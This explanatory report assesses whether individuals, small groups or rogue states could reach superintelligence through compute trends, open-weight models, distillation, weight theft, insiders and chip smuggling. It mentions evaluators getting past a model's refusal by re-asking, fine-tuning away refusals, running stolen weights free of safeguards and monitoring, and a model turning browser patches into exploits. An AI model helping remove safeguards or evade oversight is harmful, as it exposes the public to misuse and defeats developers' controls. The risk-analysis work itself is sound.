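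A critic replied that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable, and he suspected that a few wasteful models had distorted them. He argued that xAI had made up for inefficient methods in Grok 3 by using an enormous amount of compute, so almost anyone who matched it later would look efficient. When the analyst left out Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1, which the critic also suspected, the estimate of 60 fell to 44 and the estimate of 16 didn't change. The critic conceded that 3 was too low for this kind of catching up. He predicted that the capability level the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached with 3.8×10^24 FLOP in September 2025 would take about 3×10^23 FLOP a year later, a factor of 13.

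Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ho and colleagues counted pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Companies have since made large gains by training models further, especially to reason at length before they answer, and an estimate based on pre-training misses these gains. Some of them aren't real savings, though. A model that reasons at length may need less training for the same score, but it uses more compute every time it answers a question. Newer models may also score better because their developers prepared them for the tests.

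The other reason is that following is easier than leading. A follower knows that the goal can be reached and often has some idea how. It can also train its model on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. The higher estimates include these advantages, so they are more relevant to a small actor, but they are also the least reliable. If the recent pace continues, which is uncertain, a factor between 6 and 20 is more likely than either extreme.

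### How long until eight chips could repeat Grok 4?

Take again the person with eight H100s. In a year, at the same 40% of peak speed, the chips would do roughly 10^23 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. The formula for T gives the waiting time:

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Wait to match Grok 4, starting from 5×10^26 FLOP | Wait to match Kimi K2.5, starting from 5.8×10^24 FLOP |
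|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 years | 4 years |
| 6 | 5 years | 2 years |
| 16 | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 60 | 2 years | 1 year |

The last column is there because Grok 4 is an awkward starting point. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate as speculative, and other companies have reached the same level with far less compute. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released half a year later, in January 2026, scores 148 on the Capabilities Index, compared with 147 for Grok 4, and used about 1/86 of the compute. Progress over time explains only some of this difference, because two weeks after Grok 4 came out, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that scored 146 with about a hundredth of the compute. xAI, which developed Grok 4, also seems to have used its chips inefficiently.

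Newer chips would shorten the wait a little. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of AI compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At the slowest rate, someone who kept replacing his chips on the same budget would match Grok 4 after about six years instead of eight. At the fastest rate, replacing chips would make almost no difference.

These figures are all for a single capability level that the leading companies have already passed. If the best score keeps rising by 14 points a year, it will rise 28 points in two years, which is more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The calculation also assumes that a person at home learns the new methods, that his year-long run works the first time, and that the savings continue until 10^23 FLOP is enough to match Grok 4, which nobody has done with so little compute.

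The calculation can only suggest how long after the leaders a small actor might build superintelligence, not when either would do so. If, for illustration, a company built a superintelligence with 10^28 FLOP, the eight chips would fall short by a factor of 100,000. Closing that gap would take more than ten years if it shrank by a factor of 3 a year, and just under three years at a factor of 60. Whether the leaders' head start is long enough to build defences depends heavily on which estimate is right.

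### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most small actors would never train a large model, because they can download an open-weight one. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models in the world from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

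"Not clearly better" is a lenient standard, because the open model had to come out ahead in only 5% of the many recalculations Epoch AI ran with randomly redrawn test results. If the open model's score has to be strictly higher, the lag grows to six months. On any given day, the best open model was about 8 points behind, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The true lag is probably longer. Leading companies don't always release their most capable models, and Epoch AI can only score models that have results on enough public tests. Developers of open-weight models also seem to tune them more aggressively to those tests. Another comparison from 2026, using 17 tests, found open-weight models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. It also found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released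 its R1 model, and has grown since.

The developers closing these gaps are smaller than OpenAI or Google, but Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, are still companies with large budgets and many specialists. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 would have taken a person with eight H100s about 58 years, or nearly six months with a thousand H100s. At 2025 prices, the final training run alone would cost about $4 million, and Moonshot also had to pay for staff, data and failed experiments.

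A lone actor who downloads the result gets all of this for free, but only because a company chose to give it away, and the company could stop doing so.

### The lag in hacking ability

An average over many tests can hide a short lag in the abilities that matter most for safety. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how well models can break into computer systems. It gave them 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, with five attempts at each. The tasks range from ones suited to a data analyst who knows little about security to ones that usually require an expert.

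Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a model released five months earlier. AISI found lags of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack without help. One test was to take over a simulated company network of about 20 computers. This required 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. The networks also lack the defenders and alarms of a well-protected company.

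A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far. V4-Pro sometimes refused one of the short tasks, and AISI got round this by asking again. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do that with a copy running on a private machine.

The comparison ends just before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the biggest gains in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its results don't predict how soon open-weight models will match those two. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, agrees that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but found it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

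Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more recent results, which show a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability for GLM-5.3, the successor of GLM-5.2, in October 2026. Epoch AI also gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. This is strong evidence that small actors could do harm with weaker AI, but it has little bearing on whether they could build superintelligence, because training a frontier model requires very different resources from breaking into a browser.

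### Models that run on a gaming card

The largest open-weight models need a server with several expensive chips, but smaller ones fit on a single gaming graphics card. Epoch AI's latest estimate for such hardware, from August 2025, is that one Nvidia RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500, could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024, when it was among the best models available. GPT-5, released about a week after the Qwen3 model, scored 69.

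Epoch AI warns that developers often optimise small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Even so, a capability that only a few companies had at the end of one year was available on home computers before the end of the next.

Some of these models took surprisingly little compute to train. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which also fits on a gaming card, took about 5.5×10^23 FLOP. Eight H100s could do that in five and a half years, and 44 could do it in one. A start-up could afford that much compute, but it lacks OpenAI's experience, data and larger models, any of which may explain why so little compute was enough.

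Using a model over the internet is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, because of competition as well as better chips and methods. But much of the progress at the frontier has come from models that cost more to run, so the newest capabilities can be expensive even as older ones become very cheap.

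### What a small model can already do

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at the American think tank RAND, argues that governments pay too much attention to large models. Using test results from more than 5,000 open models, he found that the model size needed to average 35% across six tests fell by a factor of about ten in a year. The best model in his data scored only 52%, so he was not measuring progress at the frontier, and he accepts that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

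Puri then estimated how much computing power a criminal or propagandist would need. He started from real cases, including a network of automated accounts that spread disinformation about Brexit and a fraud that cost companies millions of dollars. He broke each case into the texts, images and voice recordings it would require, and measured how much computing each piece takes on a V100, an older Nvidia chip. Because the size of a campaign is uncertain, he repeated the calculation with many assumptions.

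Nearly all the campaigns would run on consumer hardware. Ten second-hand V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars in total, would be enough for even the highest estimates. Ordinary business uses, such as training a system to recommend products, took more compute than any of the campaigns, so tightening a limit on chips would stop those businesses before it stopped the criminals.

Puri assumed that a model with fewer than 30 billion weights would be good enough for the job, though he admits that this is not fully proven. One experiment he cites gives some support, since models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group. But all his campaigns involve running a finished model rather than training a better one, so being able to produce a million fake posts on a laptop doesn't bring anyone closer to building a superintelligence.

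### The individual who topped a leaderboard

In February 2026, Johan Land, an independent researcher, got ahead of the large companies on a well-known test of reasoning. His system solved 72.9% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, while the best models from OpenAI and Google solved about 54% on their own. ARC-AGI-2 is the harder of the two sets of grid puzzles, and the Tiny Recursive Model scored 8% on it. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified Land's result on puzzles that it doesn't publish.

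*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that asks language models for up to 29 separate answers to each puzzle. Some answers come from reasoning about the grids as text, some from looking at them as images, and some from writing a program. If the early answers agree, the system stops there to save money. Otherwise, three more model runs act as judges. Each reads all the reasoning side by side and picks the two most convincing answers.

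The judges matter because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On a public set of puzzles, the judges found seven more correct solutions than a majority vote would have. The verified test cost $38.99 per puzzle, or about $4,700 for all 120, which many hobbyists could afford.

However, Land used other developers' models. He put the final system together in December 2025 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Preview, after trying out his ideas on earlier models that autumn. He also used AI tools to help design the system and write its code. He had found a better way to use the companies' models, and he spent a tiny fraction of what they had spent building them.

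His result suggests that testing a model on its own may understate its dangers, because an outsider with a few thousand dollars may get much more out of it than the developer did. But it is weak evidence that an individual could reach superintelligence first. The companies could have cut off his access at any time, and he published his code, so they were free to copy his method. His lead was also short, since GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released that April, scored about 85% without his method.

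## What does a small actor gain by copying or stealing a model?

Land depended on OpenAI and Google for access to their models, but someone with his own copy of a model needs nobody's permission to use it. He can run it around the clock, retrain it, and ask it for things its developer would have refused. But the copy stays as good as the original was on the day he got it, and it comes without the chips, data and staff that produced it.

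### Downloading open weights

The simplest way to copy a model is to legally download one with open weights. Anyone who does this keeps the weights permanently and can train the model further on their own examples, including examples that teach it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

A copied model can be very good. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that an Artificial Analysis leaderboard placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the running cost. One leaderboard is weak evidence that the two models are equal, and broader comparisons put open-weight models some months behind.

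The downloader still lacks most of what he needs to build the next model. Developers rarely publish their training data or their full methods along with the weights. He also needs hardware. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 13 H100s just to load them.

Small actors who download a model can replace it whenever a company releases a better one, so they stay roughly the same distance behind the leaders for as long as the releases continue. They can't reach superintelligence first this way, because someone else has to build it and then decide to release it.

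### Distillation

A developer distils a closed model, called the teacher, by sending it many questions and training a weaker model, the student, to imitate its replies. The most valuable replies include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn the method as well as the answer. Companies routinely distil their own models, but the practice becomes a form of copying when the teacher belongs to someone who has forbidden it.

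In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in secret. It gave figures for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
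| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

At its peak, Alibaba's campaign allegedly made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. Moonshot's customers thought the replies came from its Kimi model. The other two companies allegedly used middlemen. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax collected them through a resale service it ran behind a shell company.

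Anthropic says it has high confidence in these attributions, but it made them from its own records and competes with the companies it accuses. It includes no replies from them. It adds that OpenAI has complained of the same practice since early 2025 and that Google has published its own findings, but all three accusers sell rival models. The table shows how much traffic Anthropic attributes to each company but not how much that traffic improved the company's models. Anthropic does say that fewer exchanges than these produced large gains in its own experiments.

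A small actor could afford the training. Suppose that Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. That makes about 1.5×10^11 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a student with 30 billion weights would need

6 × (3×10^10) × (1.5×10^11) ≈ 2.7×10^22 FLOP.

Eight H100s could train the student model in about three months if it started as a downloaded, pretrained model. Collecting the answers is harder. At one cent per exchange, they would cost $1.5 million, and a customer that large is difficult to hide. But if vendors do sell saved transcripts, a small group could buy some instead of collecting its own.

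Someone who distils a model gets the teacher's behaviour on the questions he asked, which is less than he would get from the weights. He doesn't get the teacher's safeguards, because the student learns to refuse requests only if its trainer wants it to. His copy is soon out of date, but he can update it by collecting answers from newer models. While Alibaba was allegedly collecting answers from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Zhipu was already collecting them from Opus 4.8.

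Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can use. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. The company says Zhipu stopped trying to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, after new safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu then turned to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which had weaker protection. Distillers couldn't copy a superintelligence that a company kept to itself. If the company sold access, preventing copying would depend on its own safeguards and on those of every company with a comparable model.

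### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a model's weights has the model itself, and can take one its owner never meant to sell. Anthropic trains exploratory models it doesn't plan to release, including a stronger one it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

RAND (2024) studied weight theft in detail because the weights combine everything that is expensive about a frontier model, including the compute, the data and the improvements in method. To run the model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring, a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture and enough compute for inference. The architecture is the arrangement of the calculations that use the weights, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand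 tokens for the models of the time.

A small actor who steals the best model does not get the laboratory's later improvements to it. If open-weight models are still about 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index at the time of the theft, and keep gaining 14 points a year, they will match the stolen model after about seven months. Stealing an ordinary frontier model therefore gives him its capabilities somewhat more than half a year before he could get them for free. He gains much more if companies stop releasing weights, or if the stolen model can do something decisive within those months.

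RAND counts one known case, and arguably a second, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the day leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Both companies were also giving models away at the time. There is no public proof that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model, but RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

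### Who could get past the guards?

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, from ordinary fraud to a military takeover. It then estimated which attackers could carry out each one. An amateur might have less than a 20% chance of exploiting an existing flaw in a company's machine-learning software, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance, as RAND (2024) explained when it published the study. From these estimates it built a scale of five security levels, each of which includes the protections of the levels below it:

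| Level | Attackers whom the protection should usually stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

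SL2 security should stop a lone hacker working from outside, and SL3 should stop a criminal syndicate. A lone employee is much more dangerous than a lone outsider, since RAND puts him in the same group as the syndicates. Stopping a rogue state with good hackers would take SL4 or above. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations.

In early December 2026, the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said on the record that neither is "even fully at Rand SL-3" (The Free Press Journal, 2026).

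Anthropic had already conceded much of this. According to The Free Press Journal, the company said in its August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough to stop sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had strong enough security. The admission about its own security is better evidence than two anonymous sources because it goes against Anthropic's interest, but the claim about its competitors is convenient for the company.

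Both companies say they are improving their security. According to Protothema, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it protects its models with several layers of defence, including AI tools. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic said it had postponed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The article also notes that the Financial Times gave no evidence that Chinese hackers had stolen either company's models.

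If the ratings are right, most lone hackers and criminal gangs would fail to steal the weights, but a determined intelligence service might succeed. The ratings are least reassuring about insiders, because SL3 is the first level meant to stop them and the companies may fall slightly short of it. RAND also warned in 2024 that some of the measures needed against the most capable states were not yet feasible.

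### Stealing methods through insiders

Methods are easier to steal than weights. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing the transfer. RAND points out that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, and that many more employees need to know the architecture than need access to the weights.

Someone who steals a training method gets instructions, and perhaps code. He still has to find the data and train a model, so the instructions are worth most to someone with a great many chips, such as a rival company or a state. A person with eight H100s would gain little from learning exactly how xAI trained Grok 4. The exception is a method of the kind Byrnes expects, which would need so little compute that one page of notes on it could be worth more than any existing model's weights.

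A good training method can also stay useful longer than a stolen model, which falls behind as soon as its successor appears, because the method can help with several generations of models. But the method loses its value as a secret once competitors have it too.

American prosecutors have proved one large theft of this kind. In March 2024 they charged Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with two companies in China, according to Fortune's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (2024). In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of taking thousands of pages of confidential information on China's behalf, as Reuters reported in an investigation carried by The Indian Express.

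The best-known recent case is still an allegation. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, and concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device* reports that, according to investigators, security staff found a second, similar recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

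Prosecutors say the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and agents arrested him days before a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026). CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports an allegation that a Saudi military official bought his family's plane tickets. Reuters reports that the royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

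Alfozan faces up to five years in prison for intercepting conversations, but he is not charged with taking weights or code. Even if the allegations are true, the first recorder had about two days to pick up plans and technical discussions. Such information could help a rich government decide what to build or whom to hire, but building a working model would take much more.

Outsiders have reached internal material too. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI and took details about GPT-4, although the company says he saw only chat channels open to all employees. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Hacktron says they went from there into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared store that holds most of its code. Five people told Reuters that anyone with access to that store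 could see the technical details of many projects. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere and that the store contains no model weights.

Another security firm, Cathedral Systems, claimed in October 2026 to have reached chat channels where Anthropic's staff discuss sensitive details of its models. Anthropic said the exposed data included business contacts and basic account records. The two accounts differ on whether sensitive model details were exposed, which is the most important question here.

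The Hacktron case is the most relevant to small actors because three people with a commercially available model got further into a leading laboratory than many would have expected. The size of OpenAI's codebase used to offer some protection, since an intruder could spend months looking for anything useful, but an AI agent can now do the searching.

### A stolen model that can do AI research

So far the thief has a good model that slowly goes out of date. But if the model could do AI research as well as the people who built it, the thief could use it to develop its successor. In the simplest version of this fear, one theft is enough for a small actor to reach superintelligence.

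In this example, a thief with 100 H100s and a laboratory with 100,000 have the same model. Each uses half its chips to run copies of the model and half for experiments. We assume that 25 chips can run 100 copies at once, and that each copy works as well and as fast as a human researcher but never stops, so it works about 4.4 times as many hours as a person. As before, chips average 40% of their peak speed in training.

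| | Thief with 100 chips | Laboratory with 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at work | 200 | 200,000 |
| Person-years of research per year | about 900 | about 900,000 |
| Small tests per year (10^21 FLOP each) | 630 | 630,000 |
| Larger tests per year (10^23 FLOP each) | 6 | 6,300 |
| Time to repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 | 9 years | 3 days |
| Time to repeat the training of Grok 4 | 800 years | 9.5 months |

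Two hundred copies of a stolen model would give one person a large staff of tireless researchers. Whether they could build superintelligence depends on how much research remains to be done. Byrnes's upper guess for his brain-like method is 30 person-years, which the thief's copies would complete in less than two weeks. If language models need millions of person-years, as *AI 2027* assumes, even one million would take the thief more than a thousand years, compared with a little over one year for the laboratory.

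These figures cover only thinking, not experiments. The thief's copies could come up with thousands of ideas a year, but each copy would have enough compute for only about three small tests. Each of the laboratory's copies faces the same shortage, but together they can learn from 630,000 results instead of 630, and they can check whether an idea that worked in a small model still works at full size.

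### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists have a standard formula for how far one resource can stand in for another. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both set to 1 at the start. The pace of research is then

R = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a higher ρ means that labour can more easily replace compute. Now increase L a hundredfold and leave K alone. If ρ is −1, research goes only twice as fast, and no amount of further labour will push it past that. As ρ approaches 0, research goes ten times as fast. If ρ is ½, it goes 30 times as fast.

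People who expect rapid self-improvement think the true value is towards the high end. They argue that human researchers waste a lot of compute on badly chosen tests, and that many careful AI researchers would choose better ones, stop failing runs early and learn more from each result. Better methods also reduce the compute needed for the next experiment, so K would effectively grow even without new chips.

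Sceptics reply that AI is an experimental science in which even the best researchers are often wrong about what will work. Some effects appear only in large models, and researchers can't discover them by thinking about small ones. It is hard to tell from past progress whether more research labour can make up for limited compute, because the big companies hired researchers and bought chips at the same time. Nobody has yet seen research labour grow a hundredfold while compute stayed the same.

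The value of ρ doesn't affect the thief's chances of being first, though. Even if labour is a good substitute for compute, he has only a thousandth of the laboratory's supply of each, and when K and L both fall by a factor of 1,000, so does R.

The formula may overstate the thief's disadvantage, since 200,000 researchers would often duplicate each other's work. If the pace of research grew only with the square root of the resources, the laboratory would still be about 32 times as fast as the thief, rather than 1,000 times.

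### Would the improvements build on each other?

A thief who doesn't mind being late needs only for his copies of the model to keep finding improvements. Suppose they take a year to find a way to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The larger team then looks for the next doubling. Whether that takes less than a year depends on how much harder each doubling is than the last and how much faster a team twice the size works.

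Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before and the doubled team works twice as fast, the second doubling takes nine months and the third less than seven. Ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, take less than four years. If each doubling takes three times as much research, the second takes 18 months and all ten take more than a century. A shortage of experiments slows progress further, because a team of twice the size no longer works twice as fast. So a modest difference in how quickly ideas get harder to find can determine whether progress accelerates or nearly stops.

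The best public evidence about the present comes from Anthropic, which has both the models and the chips. In its August 2026 risk report, the company says Claude writes a "large majority" of the code added to its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster, but doesn't believe it has doubled the pace. That roughly fits the idea that something other than writing code, such as experiments or human judgement, is now the limit. This is the company's assessment of itself, and Axios reports that Anthropic also sees early signs of acceleration. But if a company with such resources gets less than a doubling, a thief with the same model and 100 chips would not be able to start a runaway process today.

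A future model might do every part of the research, and we can infer little about that case from the figure for Anthropic. Even then the thief would probably be late, unless he could use the model to earn or steal access to far more chips, or there is an undiscovered method that needs very little compute. The laboratory's 200,000 researchers would also be looking for such a method.

A thief would have a better chance if the laboratory stopped work, but a short pause would hardly help him. During a six-week delay like Anthropic's, a thief with a thousandth of the compute could do about as much work as the laboratory does in an hour, or in a little over a day on the square-root assumption. If the leading companies gave up trying to build superintelligence for good, he could keep working for as many years as he stayed hidden.

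## What could a lone hacker, a small group and a rogue state each assemble?

The thief's 100 H100s would fill about a dozen servers. That is a lot of hardware for one person, but an ordinary purchase for a start-up and a trivial one for a government.

### Renting chips by the hour

Most people who need AI chips for a few months rent them in a cloud company's data centre. Renting an H100 chip cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 by August, according to Silicon Data figures in the Russian article *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026). One provider, Nebius, raised its price to $4.50 on 1 October, as Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports.

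Renting eight H100s for a year of continuous use costs between $210,000 and $315,000, at $3 to $4.50 an hour per chip. In that year they do about 10^23 FLOP. Buying them costs about the same. *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), by the chip-rental company Spheron, found single cards on sale for $25,000 to $35,000 in July, so eight would cost $200,000 to $280,000 without the server. The complete machine draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric car on a fast home charger.

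The rise in GPU rents has hurt small actors. The 10^24 FLOP of the thirty-year brain example takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which would have cost just under $1.4 million at January's price and now costs $2 million to $3 million. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rise to a run on chips, caused partly by demand for Anthropic's models and for open ones such as Kimi K2.5. Better methods still more than offset higher rents, since rents rose by about half in 2026, while even the lowest estimate has the compute requirement falling by a factor of three every year.

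A small group with $10 million could rent 250 to 380 H100s for a year and perform 3×10^24 to 5×10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. That is a normal budget for an AI start-up, and a rich criminal gang could afford it. The group would also look like a start-up to the cloud company if nobody asked what it was training.

### Pooling computers over the internet

People who can't afford a cluster could combine the computers they already have. The largest companies may instead link several of their own data centres, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) treats as a separate case. They can lay dedicated cables between their sites, but people pooling their computers have only their ordinary internet connections.

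The slow connections are the main difficulty. In normal training, all the chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. At that speed, training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, got round this by having the computers exchange less data, less often. Each participant independently trains a full copy of the model for 30 steps. It then selects the largest changes to the weights, rounds them heavily and sends only those to the others, which shrinks the messages by a factor of more than 146. Each participant then adds the combined changes to its copy and resumes training. Because strangers may join, a validator program tests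 whether samples of their contributions improve the model and penalises participants who seem to have copied someone else's work.

The resulting model has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so the run took about 5×10^23 FLOP. In March 2026 this was the largest public run of its kind, according to Lidin and colleagues. The model scored 67% on a broad test of knowledge, compared with 66% for LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre and released in 2023. But the organisers expected every participant to bring at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s, and few hobbyists own a server like that.

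In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run that did use home computers. They split a model of 8.6 billion weights into seven stages, so that a gaming card had to hold only one, and passed compressed results between stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributors supplied machines, most of which had consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. Per unit of computing power, the system processed 63% as much text as a group of H100s in one place would have.

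That is impressive engineering, but the total was only about 2.6×10^22 FLOP. About 20 H100s in one room, running at the usual 40% of peak speed, could have done the same work in the same 40 days. A small group could rent them for less than $90,000.

Epoch AI found that the largest AI training runs conducted over the internet had grown by a factor of about 20 a year since 2020, compared with about 5 for the leading companies' runs. In December 2025 the internet runs were still about 1,000 times smaller than the companies' runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years.

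Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for that long, because the networks would run out of willing participants. Its best precedent is Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak the project reached 2.4×10^18 FLOP per second. A hundred days at that rate would give about 2×10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A comparison with the Bitcoin network gives a higher figure. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build an AI data centre that could train a model with 3×10^27 FLOP. But people run Bitcoin machines to earn money, and the machines can't train AI.

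From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but won't match the largest training runs this decade. Larger networks also use compute less efficiently. With a common version of the method, splitting training across eight groups of chips instead of one wastes about a third of the compute, and Epoch AI's simple extrapolation implies that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute for the same result.

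A lone actor who wants to keep his training run secret has a worse problem, because he would have to persuade thousands of strangers to help him, and they would know about it. He could hijack their computers instead, as criminals already do to mine cryptocurrency, but nobody is known to have trained a large model that way. Training over the internet is therefore more likely to produce good open-weight models in public than a secret superintelligence.

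### How smugglers get chips past export controls

A government can spend far more than $10 million, but American export controls restrict sales of the best chips to China, and broader sanctions cut off North Korea, Iran and Russia. These governments need either a smuggler or a foreign data centre that doesn't know who its customer is.

Nearly all the evidence about smuggling concerns China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled there by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* cites customs records that may also reflect smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion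 of exports to China.

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a senior vice president of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two other men with running one such scheme, according to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). A company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of which allegedly went to China. Prosecutors say the men forged documents and set up fake equipment for inspectors to count. Super Micro was not a defendant and said the men had broken its rules. In October agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company for allegedly smuggling another $300 million of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

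If an eight-chip server costs $300,000 to $500,000, the $510 million in the Super Micro case would have bought around 10,000 chips, so a single scheme could supply a substantial cluster.

Chinese buyers did not have to pay much extra for controlled chips. TweakTown's *China has 'renting services' for NVIDIA AI GPUs* gave a black-market price of $23,000 to $30,000 per H100 in 2024. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and the server listings that gave a stock figure advertised about 1,200 chips each on average. CNAS warns that these figures are probably unreliable, since sellers can advertise chips they don't have.

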